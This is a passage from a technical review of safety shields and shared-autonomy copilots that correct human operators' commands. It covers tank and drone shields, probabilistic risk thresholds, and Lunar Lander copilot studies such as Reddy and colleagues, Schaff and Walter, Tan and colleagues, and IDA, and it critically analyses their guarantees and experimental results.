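Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks a command only if the environment could then cause a failure by behaving in a way the model allows. But the operator may know something the model leaves out. At 95 liters, an operator who knows someone is about to run a bath could safely open the valve, but the shield would still block the command.

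### Correcting a command and handing control back

A shield can act before the operator chooses a command, by offering a list of safe ones, or afterwards, by replacing the command if it is unsafe. The two designs give much the same result when the valve has only two settings, but with more options, a correcting shield has to pick the replacement. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version, it picks an arbitrary safe command. They suggest having the learning program output a ranked list of commands, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

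A poor correction can force more corrections later. Könighofer and colleagues' 2017 paper illustrates this with traffic lights on two crossing roads. Under the rules, the two lights must never be green together, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. A faulty controller turns both lights green, and at the next step turns only the first road's light green.

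One shield corrects the error by giving green to the second road alone. It has to override the controller again at the next step, because green cannot switch directly from the second road to the first. Another shield turns both lights red. It can then allow the controller's next command, so it overrides the controller only once.

Bloem and colleagues turned this into a guarantee with a shield that leaves every correct command alone and, after an error, may deviate from the controller's commands for at most k steps in a row. The shield cannot determine which permitted command the controller should have given, so it tracks all the possibilities and narrows them down as more commands arrive. If the controller makes a second error during those k steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its deviations.

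A guarantee that the shield will quickly return control to the human operator limits how long an intervention lasts but not how large it is. Measured by duration, a shield that sends a drone in the opposite direction for one step interferes less than one that nudges it slightly for three steps.

### A drone operator who falls out of step

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) describes a surveillance mission in which no shield can guarantee that it will hand back control within any fixed number of steps. The operator gives a drone high-level orders, such as to watch a certain location. A planning program turns each order into waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot.

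The map has 15 waypoints and the mission has six rules. For example, the drone may fly only between connected waypoints, must leave a restricted zone within two steps, and must return to its landing site within ten steps of a low-battery signal. Another rule requires it to visit certain waypoints within seven steps if a ground sensor reports a possible target. This rule serves the mission more than safety. An operator who judged the report a false alarm would still have to send the drone.

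Suppose the operator orders the drone to watch waypoint 12, which lies in the restricted zone. The drone arrives, and the planner commands it to stay. The shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead, to keep it within the two-step limit. The operator then orders it to waypoint 13, which is next to 12 but not to 15. The planner issues commands as if the drone were still at 12, so the shield has to route it through waypoint 14. If the operator now orders it back to 12, the shield diverts it again. One correction can lead to an endless series of others.

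Humphrey and colleagues' remedy is the "admissible" shield. If the number of deviations can be limited, this shield guarantees the lowest possible limit. Otherwise, it chooses the corrections that would end soonest if the operator and planner happened to cooperate. For instance, if the planner's assumed position for the drone is waypoint 13 and the operator orders the drone to wait there, the real drone can catch up from waypoint 14.

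No human operators took part in this study. Humphrey and colleagues model the operator and the planner as a single system that sends waypoints, and their results are shield computation times. On the 15-waypoint map, these ranged from 12 seconds for the connection rule alone to 690 seconds for that rule combined with the battery rule. No run combined more than four of the six rules. The example also depends on the planner not detecting when the shield has diverted the drone. A person who could see the drone's real position might give a different order.

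### Offering only safe commands

Könighofer and colleagues used the same mission in 2017 but placed the shield before the operator, who now chooses waypoints directly from a list that contains only safe ones. The drone therefore always follows the operator's commands, and the shield never takes control that it would have to hand back.

The shield also explains why it removed a command from the list. It finds the "unsafe core", a set of rules that together forbid the command but would not if any one of them were dropped. It can then work out how events after the command could lead to a violation. In the simulator, a drone at waypoint 11 has already spent two steps in the restricted zone. The display disables waypoints 11 and 12, leaves 3 and 10 available, and gives the reason in a corner of the screen.

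These shields and their explanations took at most about 12 seconds to compute, though on a faster computer. The combination of rules that had taken 690 seconds now took 1.6 seconds. A correcting shield needs more computation because it has to track everything the operator might have meant.

The paper demonstrates the display but reports no trial with operators, so it doesn't show whether people understand the explanations or make better choices with them. Lists of safe commands also suit slow decisions better than fast ones. A drone operator has time to read a list before picking the next waypoint, but a driver can't check a list of safe steering angles before each turn of the wheel.

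### When every command carries some risk

A shield of the kind described so far refuses any command that could lead to failure, however unlikely that is. In a gusty wind or a crowded warehouse, this may rule out almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risk of each command with that of the safest one available. The risk of a command is the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, assuming that every later command is as safe as possible. The shield allows a command if

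δ × (risk of the command) ≤ (risk of the safest command).

The designer chooses δ between 0, where the shield blocks nothing, and 1, where the operator may give only the safest commands. If the safest command has a 1 percent risk, δ = 0.5 allows risks of up to 2 percent and δ = 0.1 allows up to 10 percent.

Oddly, this rule gives an operator more freedom in more dangerous situations. If some command has no risk, the right-hand side is 0, and any δ above 0 forbids even a one-in-a-million risk. The operator of a machine that can always stop safely would therefore gain nothing from a lower positive δ. When every command is already very risky, the rule lets the operator double that risk.

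There are other ways to set the threshold. The shield for a simulated car and pedestrian in *Towards Responsible AI* compares chances of avoiding a crash. It allows a command whose chance is at least λ times the best available. In Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, the rule is a fixed limit on the risk itself. The three rules can treat the same command differently:

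| Safest risk | Risk of operator's command | Relative risk, δ = 0.5 | Relative chance of avoidance, λ = 0.95 | Fixed limit, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | refuse | allow | allow |
| 1% | 4% | refuse | allow | allow |
| 20% | 22% | allow | allow | refuse |
| 20% | 40% | allow | refuse | refuse |

Comparing the chances of avoiding a crash seems the best of the three for a human operator. It allows small risks when things are going well and is strict about large increases in risk when they are not. The fixed limit is easier to explain, but in the last two rows it blocks even the safest command, so the designer must specify a fallback for such states.

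Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that looked ten steps ahead on programs learning to play Pac-Man. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1 to 7 percent, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the program never won with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield could also lower δ when the player stopped making progress and restore it afterwards. A similar rule might help a human operator who is stuck, if slow progress is a sign of too much caution.

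The 2025 review shows how the risk limit affects the route. A simulated drone had to deliver a package in wind that had a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course at each step. Without a shield, the learning program took the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings. With a limit of 3 or 5 percent on the risk over 20 steps, it still flew between them but kept slightly further away. With a limit of zero, it had to fly all the way around them, so an operator under that limit would lose the direct route.

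### Small risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each command does not limit the total risk. In another example from the review, an operator makes four choices in a row, each between a safe command and one with a 10 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is supposed to be at most 10 percent. The shield allows the risky command each time because the operator could choose only safe commands from then on. An operator who takes the risk all four times has a 34 percent chance of disaster.

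A shield could instead count risky commands and allow only one, but it would then restrict operators because of risks they had already survived. In their review, Könighofer and colleagues prefer the shield without a memory and accept that it may exceed the overall limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep risk within a set limit without interfering with some drivers who would have stayed within it anyway. Suppose that chance sends a driver to one of two junctions with equal probability. Each has a safe turn and a fatal one, and the permitted total risk is 50 percent. A driver who would take the fatal turn only at the left junction is within the limit, and so is a driver who would take it only at the right. The shield sees only the junction that the driver has reached, so to leave both drivers alone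 it must allow both fatal turns. A third driver, who would take the fatal turn at either junction, would then certainly die, which exceeds the limit.

A shield must therefore either sometimes block an operator whose overall behavior is acceptable or sometimes let the total risk exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep to the limit and become more permissive as they process logs of past behavior, which help determine where the shield allows risk. With a human operator, such a shield could reserve the permitted risk for the kinds of risks that operator tends to take, but the experiments did not involve people.

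### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the environment can do. Suppose the water pressure rises and the tank fills at 3 liters per second. The shield still lets the operator open the valve at 93 liters, and after three seconds up to 9 liters have arrived and the tank has overflowed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any behavior outside the model counts as a win for the valve player, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the shield does afterwards.

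*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows, however, that an inaccurate model can still keep a system safe if its errors are pessimistic. Such errors in effect widen the safety margin. If the inflow never actually exceeds 1.5 liters per second, the tank cannot overflow, but the shield needlessly refuses to open the valve at 94 and 95 liters.

The shield also needs information about the current state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) gives systems with unreliable sensors a safety guarantee that weakens with every step. If the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99 percent per step, it falls to 37 percent over 100 steps, which is less than two minutes for the tank. These figures are lower bounds, so the real system may be much safer.

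Poor sensing can also leave the shield with no command to offer. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls such states "stuck", and its proof has to assume that they never occur. Suppose the valve is open and the gauge is so poor that the level could be anywhere from 3 to 98 liters. Closing the valve might empty the tank, and leaving it open might make it overflow. The 2025 review recommends choosing a fallback in advance for states where no command counts as safe, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky option. With this gauge, even the fallback might empty the tank or make it overflow.

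## Lunar Lander copilots that change the pilot's action as little as possible

A shield needs a model of the machine. Engineers can avoid the need for a model by training the assistant in a simulator, where it crashes many times and learns from its score which commands turn out badly. Researchers often test such assistants on a video game called Lunar Lander. They call the assistant the copilot and the human operator the pilot.

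### The game

Atari developed the original game in 1979. The player must land a small spacecraft on a pad without crashing. The spacecraft has a main engine and side engines, like the lander in Broad and colleagues' study. Each flight starts at the top of the screen with a random push. Eight numbers describe the state: two for position, two for velocity, one for angle, one for rate of turn, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the official description of the current version, lists a discrete form, in which each engine is on or off, and a continuous form, in which the player also sets the thrust. A flight lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second.

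The score defines what counts as a catastrophe. According to the notes in the game's code, *lunar lander*, a crash loses 100 points and a safe landing earns 100. Each step of main-engine thrust loses 0.3 points, and flying slowly and upright earns points. A flight that scores 200 counts as a solution. A shield forbids crashes, but this score only penalizes them. The penalty is the same as for running the main engine for 333 steps, or about seven seconds, so a program that maximizes its score may trade one penalty against the other.

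### The tolerance rule

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) moved the landing pad to a random place before each flight. Only the pilot could see the two flags marking the pad, so the copilot needed the pilot's commands to find it.

The copilot is a neural network that estimates a value Q for each of six commands: steer left, steer right or neither, with the main engine on or off. Q is the expected total score if the lander carries out that command now and flies as well as possible afterwards. The network also receives the pilot's command as an input, so it can learn what a command to steer left, in a given state, suggests about where the pad is.

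A copilot that always chose the command with the highest value would ignore the pilot, who could then no longer learn from the effects of their own commands. Reddy and colleagues instead let the copilot accept any command a that satisfies

Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × (Q(best) − Q(worst)).

The copilot carries out the acceptable command nearest to the pilot's, meaning the one that matches it in steering, main engine or both. The tolerance α determines which commands are acceptable. At α = 0 only the best command is acceptable, and at α = 1 all of them are.

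Suppose three commands have values of 100, 99 and 98, and α = 0.4. Subtracting the lowest value leaves 2, 1 and 0. An acceptable command must have an adjusted value of at least 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the copilot rejects the second command, although its original value is only one point below the best.

Now suppose the values are 100, 0 and −100. After the subtraction they are 200, 100 and 0, and the threshold is 120. The copilot refuses the middle command again, but this time the command would have lost 100 points, as many as a crash. If α is 0.6, the copilot accepts the middle command in both cases. The rule compares each loss with the range of values available at that moment, so no setting of α makes the copilot accept trivial losses and refuse fatal ones.

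Without the subtraction, negative values could leave no command that qualifies. If the best command were worth −10 and α were 0.4, for example, a command would have to be worth at least −6. The subtraction also means that adding 50 points to every value, or doubling them all, doesn't change which commands qualify. Oddly, though, it makes the copilot refuse the worst command at any tolerance below 1, unless all the commands are equally good. This happens even high above the ground, where the pilot has plenty of time to correct a poor choice.

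### Twelve players and a copilot

Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot with 12 people. The researchers made the lander's legs tougher because the standard game was too hard for human players. The copilot first trained alone and then on data from the person it would assist. The tolerance was 0.6 while the player pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so a player who let go of the keys gave the copilot full control. An extra key let players command "no engines" without letting go. After 20 practice flights, each person flew 30 times with the copilot and 30 times without, and the researchers varied which came first.

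Every player landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The players found it useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the lander, which slowed the descent.

With human pilots, the copilot reached the pad more often than it did alone, but it also crashed more often. Disconnecting the pilot would therefore have reduced crashes, but the copilot alone had little information about where to go. In a simulation without a pilot, it landed on the pad in under 3 percent of flights.

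The copilot reduced simulated pilots' crashes more than it increased their successes. Reddy and colleagues built a "laggy" pilot by taking a program that flies well and making it repeat its previous command 85 percent of the time. The copilot cut this pilot's crashes from 75 to 19 percent of flights but raised its successes only from 15 to 29 percent, so more than half of the assisted flights ended in neither a crash nor a success.

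In a second experiment, four people flew a real quadrotor drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at an object, and only they knew which object. The tolerance was 1 while the person pressed a key, so the copilot never overrode a command, and 0 when the person let go. People turned the camera towards the object and then left most of the flying to the copilot. They succeeded more often than when they flew alone, although Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from so few people mainly anecdotal. The experiment is still a useful comparison because the copilot helped without overriding any commands.

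### The smallest correction that keeps the score up

The tolerance rule works only if there is a short list of commands to compare. It also relies on values that include the reward for landing at the pilot's chosen site, so a copilot that misreads the pilot's goal will misjudge the commands. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, removed both requirements. Their copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command:

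a = a_h + a_r,

where a_h is the pilot's command, a_r is the correction and a is what the engines do. If the pilot asks for a thrust of 0.3 and the correction is 0.2, the engine fires at 0.5.

During training, the copilot looks for the smallest corrections that keep a safety score above a floor d:

minimize E[‖a_r‖] subject to J > d, where J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here ‖a_r‖ is the size of the correction and E is the average over many flights. R is a reward that does not depend on the pilot's goal. It penalizes crashing and leaving the screen, slightly penalizes using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight. As before, γ discounts later rewards.

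The copilot could meet the safety floor by canceling everything the pilot does, so training also minimizes the size of its corrections to discourage this. The training program balances the two aims with a coefficient λ, which rises while the safety score is below the floor and falls once it is above. In the training signal, the safety score has a relative weight of λ/(1 + λ), and the size of the correction has the rest. At λ = 3, for example, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

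A floor on the average score does not protect any particular flight. If a safe flight earns 100 points, a crash earns −100, and the floor is 80, the copilot meets the floor as long as at most one flight in ten ends in a crash. If nine pilots fly equally often in training, the copilot could let one of them crash on almost 90 percent of their flights, keep the other eight safe, and still meet the floor. A shield's guarantee, by contrast, covers every state in its model. The average also covers only the pilots in training, and the training program reaches the floor only approximately.

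### Two studies with 16 players

Training took 100 million steps, which is far too many for a person. Schaff and Walter therefore recorded nine people playing Lunar Lander and trained a neural network to imitate each of them. The networks crashed on 99.6 percent of flights, but they made the kinds of mistakes that beginners make, and the copilot trained by correcting those mistakes.

Sixteen new players then tried this copilot and a placebo that left their commands alone, without being told which was which. They flew 20 test flights with each. The copilot significantly raised every player's success rate, to an average of 90 percent. The same players also flew to a target floating somewhere on the screen, a task the copilot had never trained for. Every player again improved significantly, which is good evidence that the copilot did not depend on one goal. Players rated the copilot as more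 consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo never changed their commands. Schaff and Walter suggest this is because the players were unfamiliar with how the lander moves.

In the second study, another 16 people did a harder task, flying a simulated drone to a floating target in gusty air. This time the copilot significantly reduced crashes for 11 of them but significantly raised successes for only seven. Players often remarked that it overrode their commands to steady the drone, and more of their flights ran out of time. They still preferred it to the placebo.

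### Swapping the pilots

Schaff and Walter also trained copilots with different simulated pilots and then tested them with each other's pilots. Their laggy pilot repeated its previous command 80 percent of the time, and their noisy pilot chose a random command half the time. The table gives the success rate and then the crash rate, as percentages of 1,000 flights.

| Copilot trained with | Lander: laggy pilot | Lander: imitated beginners | Drone: laggy pilot | Drone: noisy pilot |
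|---|---|---|---|---|
| no copilot | 38.9 / 56.7 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 67.6 / 23.4 | 77.2 / 21.2 |
| laggy pilot | 55.2 / 39.7 | 0.9 / 98.8 | 6.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 7.5 |
| noisy pilot | 82.8 / 7.3 | 14.7 / 48.1 | 70.0 / 20.2 | 91.7 / 0.2 |
| imitated beginners | 62.4 / 29.3 | 0.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 20.0 | 86.8 / 0.2 |

A copilot can fail to help a new pilot because its training never included that pilot's mistakes. The Lunar Lander copilot trained with the laggy pilot barely helped the imitated beginners, who still crashed on 98.8 percent of flights. A laggy pilot takes the right actions late, whereas a beginner gets into states that the laggy pilot seldom reaches. The noisy pilot's random commands take the lander to many more states. Schaff and Walter suspect that this variety is why the copilot trained with the noisy pilot helped even the laggy pilot more than the laggy pilot's own copilot did.

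The same command can also mean different things from different pilots. Reddy and colleagues simulated a pilot that ignored gravity and fired only the side engines, to push the lander towards the pad. This pilot's "left" means that the pad is on the left and the copilot must do the rest of the flying, while a laggy pilot's "left" is usually a good command given a moment too late. A copilot trained with the side-engine pilot got that pilot's lander onto the pad in 46 percent of flights, but a copilot trained with the laggy pilot never got it there.

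The worst result in the table came from a copilot that had trained with the same pilot it was tested with, so bad pairing does not explain it. In the drone task, this copilot cut the laggy pilot's crash rate from 23.4 to 0.8 percent, but it also cut the success rate from 67.6 to 6.0 percent. About 93 percent of flights ended with neither a crash nor a success. Yet the pilot's average reward rose from −24 to −0.3, while the other two copilots raised it only to −21. A designer who looked only at crashes and reward would have picked this copilot as the best of the three. The result resembles the safety trap described for guide dogs, in which the assistant prevents harm by keeping the person from reaching the destination.

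The table can also make a copilot look worse than it is. Imitated beginners stopped crashing with the copilot that had trained on them, but they almost never landed. Real players with the same copilot landed on 90 percent of flights. Presumably a person can start to aim for the pad once the lander stops tumbling, whereas the imitators had only learned to copy people whose landers were out of control.

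### Penalties and budgets

In Schaff and Walter's method, the designer has to choose a minimum score, which requires knowing what score is achievable. The copilots in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) instead maximize the score while limiting how often they change the pilot's command.

In the penalty version, the copilot loses λ points at every step where it intervenes. It therefore intervenes only when it expects to gain more than λ points, after allowing for the penalties it will incur later. Unlike the tolerance rule, a penalty can separate small losses from large ones:

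| Values of the three commands | Pilot chooses | Tolerance α = 0.4 | Tolerance α = 0.6 | Penalty λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 99, 98 | 99 | refuse | allow | allow |
| 100, 0, −100 | 0 | refuse | allow | refuse |

The penalty λ is hard to choose because it is measured in points, so a suitable value depends on how the game keeps score. In a small grid world, where stepping into water lost the player 10 points and reaching the goal earned 10, a copilot with a high λ intervened only to keep the player out of the water. As Tan and colleagues lowered λ, the copilot also began to steer the player to the goal.

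The budget version limits how many times the copilot can intervene per flight. After that, every pilot command goes through, even one that will crash the lander. Each corrected step counts as one intervention, so at 50 steps per second, a budget of 50 allows one second of correction in total. The budget worked very badly for a laggy pilot, whose flights lasted much longer than the others'.

A third version adjusts the penalty automatically. The designer chooses a target, such as intervening 10 percent of the time, and λ rises when the copilot intervenes more than that and falls when it intervenes less. The copilot kept intervening often even when the target was zero, because it still stepped in whenever the gain in score outweighed the penalty. These results don't support Tan and colleagues' description of the 10 percent setting as a way for users to say that they don't want to lose control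 more than 10 percent of the time.

The fixed penalty did best, reaching a given score with fewer interventions than the tolerance rule for nearly every simulated pilot. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible score while intervening 21 percent of the time. The self-adjusting penalty did about as well as the tolerance rule, and so did the budget except with the laggy pilot. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether fewer interventions would make people feel more in control.

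Counting interventions is also only one way to measure how little a copilot interferes. A copilot that changes every command by 1 percent scores well on Schaff and Walter's measure but gets the worst possible score on a count. A copilot that reverses the pilot's thrust once, at a critical moment, scores well on a count, but the pilot may well find it more intrusive than the constant small changes.

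### Different versions of the same game

Schaff and Walter warn that their copilot's scores are not strictly comparable with those of Reddy and colleagues' copilot. Schaff and Walter's players succeeded on 90 percent of flights, while Reddy and colleagues' players succeeded on between 30 and 80 percent. Schaff and Walter's players could vary the thrust. Reddy and colleagues' players could only switch engines on and off, but their lander had tougher legs. Also, only one of the two copilots adapted to each player.

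The simulated pilots also differ between studies, even when they share a name. Without help, the laggy pilot landed on 15 percent of flights in Reddy and colleagues' game and 39 percent in Schaff and Walter's. Reddy and colleagues' noisy pilot acted at random 30 percent of the time and landed on 15 percent of flights, while Schaff and Walter's acted at random 50 percent of the time but landed on 20 percent. Comparisons within a study, such as Tan and colleagues' test of the tolerance rule against penalties, are much more informative than comparisons across studies.

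### Copilots since 2025

Later researchers have tried to do without the training pilot. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a copilot only on recordings of expert flying. The copilot treats the pilot's command as an expert's command with noise added, and removes the noise to get a nearby command that an expert might have given in the same state. A setting controls how much noise the copilot assumes, and therefore how far it may move the command. This takes one or two milliseconds. An earlier method of the same kind takes 10 to 19, which would use up at least half of a 20-millisecond step.

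The best version of this copilot raised a laggy pilot's landing rate from 40 to 91 percent and a noisy pilot's from 26 to 89 percent. It helped least with a pilot that gave the right commands at about half strength, whose rate rose only from 75 to 80 percent at best. Half-strength thrust may be hard to recognize as an error because experts sometimes use it too. The landing pad never moved in this version of the game, so the copilot could learn from the recordings where to land as well as how to stay upright. Sun and colleagues warn that a copilot trained on very uniform experts may reject safe but unconventional commands.

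Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, kept the training pilot, a simulated stand-in for the human, but made it easier to build. They recorded less than five minutes of a person controlling a robot arm. In the simulator, the training pilot finds moments in the recording when the arm was in a similar position and replays a short run of the person's commands. Because it only replays real commands, with small variations, it doesn't produce strange ones when the copilot moves the arm somewhere new.

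The choice of stand-in made a large difference. In a simulated peg-insertion task, an expert pilot working alone achieved a progress score of 0.99 out of 1. The score fell to 0.44 with a copilot trained on a neural-network imitator, but only to 0.93 with one trained on replayed commands from the same small amount of data. The replay method helped weaker pilots a great deal, raising a noisy pilot's score on a nut-threading task from 0.24 to 0.69. In tests on a real robot arm, 12 novices and four experienced operators also did better with the copilot.

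Recordings of unassisted work still cannot show how people change their actions once they have a copilot. People may also learn less with one. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tested 60 people on racing and parallel parking in a driving simulator. One group practiced alone, and another practiced with a program that supplied 80 percent of the control. A third group's program steered them towards situations where help made the most difference, then reduced its help once they arrived. The theory was that people learn most in those situations. On the racetrack, the third group's unassisted lap times improved about five times as much as those of the group with constant heavy help, but less than those of people who practiced alone. The third group had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practiced alone.

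These results show that heavy assistance can slow learning, at least over an hour. They are weaker evidence about copilots that interfere as little as possible. Srivastava and colleagues found that their method led to better unassisted flying on Lunar Lander than Reddy and colleagues' copilot did, but the learners were programs. An earlier, small study by Broad and colleagues suggested that assistance can help people learn, since human lander pilots who practiced with a safety assistant later flew the hardest course better alone.

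As robots have become more capable, humans have sometimes become the ones correcting them. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. On two unfamiliar real-world tasks, the model alone succeeded in 8 percent of attempts, and people steering the arm by hand succeeded in 35 percent. The study then tested three ways of combining them. When people could take over completely by touching the controls, the success rate was 77 percent. It was 67 percent when the arm gave the model's commands more weight the more they agreed with the person's, and 64 percent when the arm averaged the two. In all three cases, people steered less than half the time.

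Reddy and colleagues had used the complete takeover with their drone, and on the real arm it received the most first-place votes from users. In simulation, averaging the user's and the model's commands did no better than steering by hand. One simulated task required a long movement opposite to the direction the model had chosen, and with equal weights the two commands largely canceled out.

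## A copilot that steps in only when every goal is worse off

The Lunar Lander copilots described so far depend on a number the designer must choose, such as a tolerance, a penalty for intervening or an amount of noise to remove. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a rule that needs no such number. In this method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), the copilot replaces the pilot's command only if its own would be better for every goal the pilot might have.

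This copilot steps in only when the pilot's command is worse than the alternative for every possible landing site, so it doesn't have to guess where the pilot wants to land. It also doesn't need a failure set, because it identifies bad actions by comparing them with better ones.

### An expert, a copilot and a score

McMahan and colleagues built the system in three steps.

1. They trained an expert program that could see the goal. Training also produced an estimate Q(s, a | g), which is the expected total score if the lander takes action a in state s and the expert then flies it to goal g.
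2. They recorded 10 million of the expert's actions, deleted the goal from the recordings, and trained a copilot on them. Like Sun and colleagues' copilot, it corrects the pilot's command by removing noise.
3. They wrote a rule that compares the pilot's command a_p with the copilot's command a_c for each of the n possible goals. A goal counts +1 if the copilot's command has the higher value and −1 if the pilot's does. The advantage score is the average:

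A = (1/n) Σ sign[Q(s, a_c | g) − Q(s, a_p | g)].

The copilot acts only when A = 1, meaning its command is better for every goal. If the goal could be anywhere in an area, the program checks a sample of 1,000 points, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

Suppose there are three landing sites and the lander is leaning slightly to the right. The pilot fires an engine to go further right, while the copilot would level the lander.

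| Landing site | Value of pilot's command | Value of copilot's command | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 40 | 70 | +1 |
| middle | 55 | 75 | +1 |
| right | 80 | 72 | −1 |

The score is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the pilot keeps control. A moment later, the lander is leaning so far that the same command would flip it over. The pilot's command is now worth about −90 for all three sites, while the copilot's is worth about 30. The score is now 1, so the copilot takes over and levels the lander.

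The score doesn't depend on the size of each difference. In the first case, the pilot would keep control even if the command were worth −100 for the left and middle sites. But the copilot would replace a command that was only one point worse for every site, so an intervention doesn't always mean the pilot was about to crash.

### Eight players

McMahan and colleagues tested IDA on eight people who had never played the game. The landing pad appeared in one of nine places, and only the player could see which. Each person flew 90 times alone, 90 times with IDA and 90 times with a constant copilot, which used the same diffusion model but corrected every command. Nobody told the players which version they were flying. The table gives the average percentage of flights that had each outcome. Crashes include flying off the screen.

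| | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Constant copilot | 68.2 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| IDA | 91.7 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The constant copilot kept the lander from crashing but often kept it from landing too, or let it land in the wrong place. IDA almost eliminated both problems, but players crashed more than twice as often with IDA as with the constant copilot. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, and with eight players it could be due to chance.

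If the difference is real, IDA produced 23.5 more landings on target per 100 flights, but also 4.6 more crashes. That is worthwhile in a video game, but not where a crash would be more than about five times as bad as a successful landing is good, as it would be with people on board.

The players also rated how easy the task was, how much in control they felt, and how much their inputs affected the flight. They rated IDA significantly higher than the constant copilot on all three, and about as high as flying alone on the last, which was meant to measure autonomy. IDA intervened mostly right after the random push at the start of a flight and near touchdown.

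McMahan and colleagues compared IDA with Tan and colleagues' intervention penalty only on simulated pilots. They argue that a copilot should avoid unnecessary interventions, whereas a penalty discourages all interventions equally. To make the comparison fairer, they also combined their rule with a simpler copilot network like the one in the penalty method. With this network, their rule raised a noisy pilot's success rate from 21 to 83 percent and a laggy pilot's from 61 to 96 percent. The penalty method reached 58 and 76 percent. The two pilots crashed in 4 and 8 percent of flights with the penalty method, compared with 0.7 and 0 percent with their rule. They give only one result per pilot for the penalty method, although its behavior depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

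### What the theorem guarantees

The paper includes a theorem about the expected total reward J, with later rewards discounted. It makes two claims:

- If the pilot's commands are nearly the best available, J with IDA is at least J for the pilot alone.
- If the pilot's commands are nearly the worst available, J with IDA is at least J for the constant copilot.

The first claim holds if the pilot's goal is on the list and the expert's value estimates are accurate. When the pilot gives the best command for that goal, no other command would serve it better, so the copilot doesn't step in.

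The proof of the second claim wrongly assumes that whenever the copilot doesn't intervene, the pilot's command is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal. The copilot also doesn't intervene when the pilot's command is better for just one goal, as in the first case above. Suppose a pilot wants to land at the left site but has mixed up the flags, and keeps giving the command that is worst for the left site and best for the right. IDA never intervenes, and the lander goes to the wrong site. The claim is sure to hold only if the pilot's commands are nearly the worst for every goal, as when the lander is about to flip.

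Most people are neither nearly perfect nor nearly as bad as possible. For them, the proof gives a weaker bound:

J(IDA) ≥ J(pilot) − βR(γ/(1 − γ))²D.

Here β is a weighted rate of intervention, R is the range of possible rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's commands differ. If γ = 0.99, the squared term is 9,801. Two pilots' discounted total rewards can never differ by more than R/(1 − γ), which is 100R in this case. The bound is therefore informative only if β × D is below about 0.01, which means that the copilot hardly ever intervenes or its commands hardly differ from the pilot's. The evidence that IDA helps ordinary players comes from the experiments.

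### Which goals to list

A single unusual goal can prevent every useful intervention. Suppose the designer starts with nine landing sites as goals and adds a tenth goal of crashing into a hill for a film. When a pilot is about to hit the hill, the copilot's command is better for nine goals and worse for one. The score is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the copilot lets the lander crash. If the designer listed everything a person could conceivably want, the copilot would probably never act.

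The designer could let the copilot act at a score of 0.8, but would then have to choose a threshold again, and the copilot would override a pilot who really was making the film. McMahan and colleagues suggest removing unlikely goals or giving them less weight. Either way, the designer decides what operators may reasonably want. Under this rule, an action counts as catastrophic only if the designer has left out the goals it would serve.

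Leaving out a goal has the opposite effect. A pilot may want to hover to look at something on the ground. If the copilot's list of goals contains only landing sites, a command to descend may be better for all of them, and the copilot will override a pilot who has made no mistake.

McMahan and colleagues tested inexact goal lists on a simulated robot arm that had to touch targets. A noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with IDA. The rate with IDA was 2.9 when it used places the arm could move to next instead of the real goals, and 2.4 when the expert had trained on only five targets. Inexact lists therefore reduced the benefit but did not remove it. However, every goal on these lists was still a point to touch, and a list that omits a whole kind of task could do much worse. *Assistron* (2026) similarly criticizes the many shared autonomy methods that assume a known set of candidate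 goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) adds that copilots trained on expert actions may struggle with tasks the experts never performed.

### Values that assume an expert

The value Q assumes that the expert takes over after the current command. But the expert needs to know the goal, so it cannot fly the lander during a real flight. Instead, the pilot keeps flying, with occasional help from the copilot.

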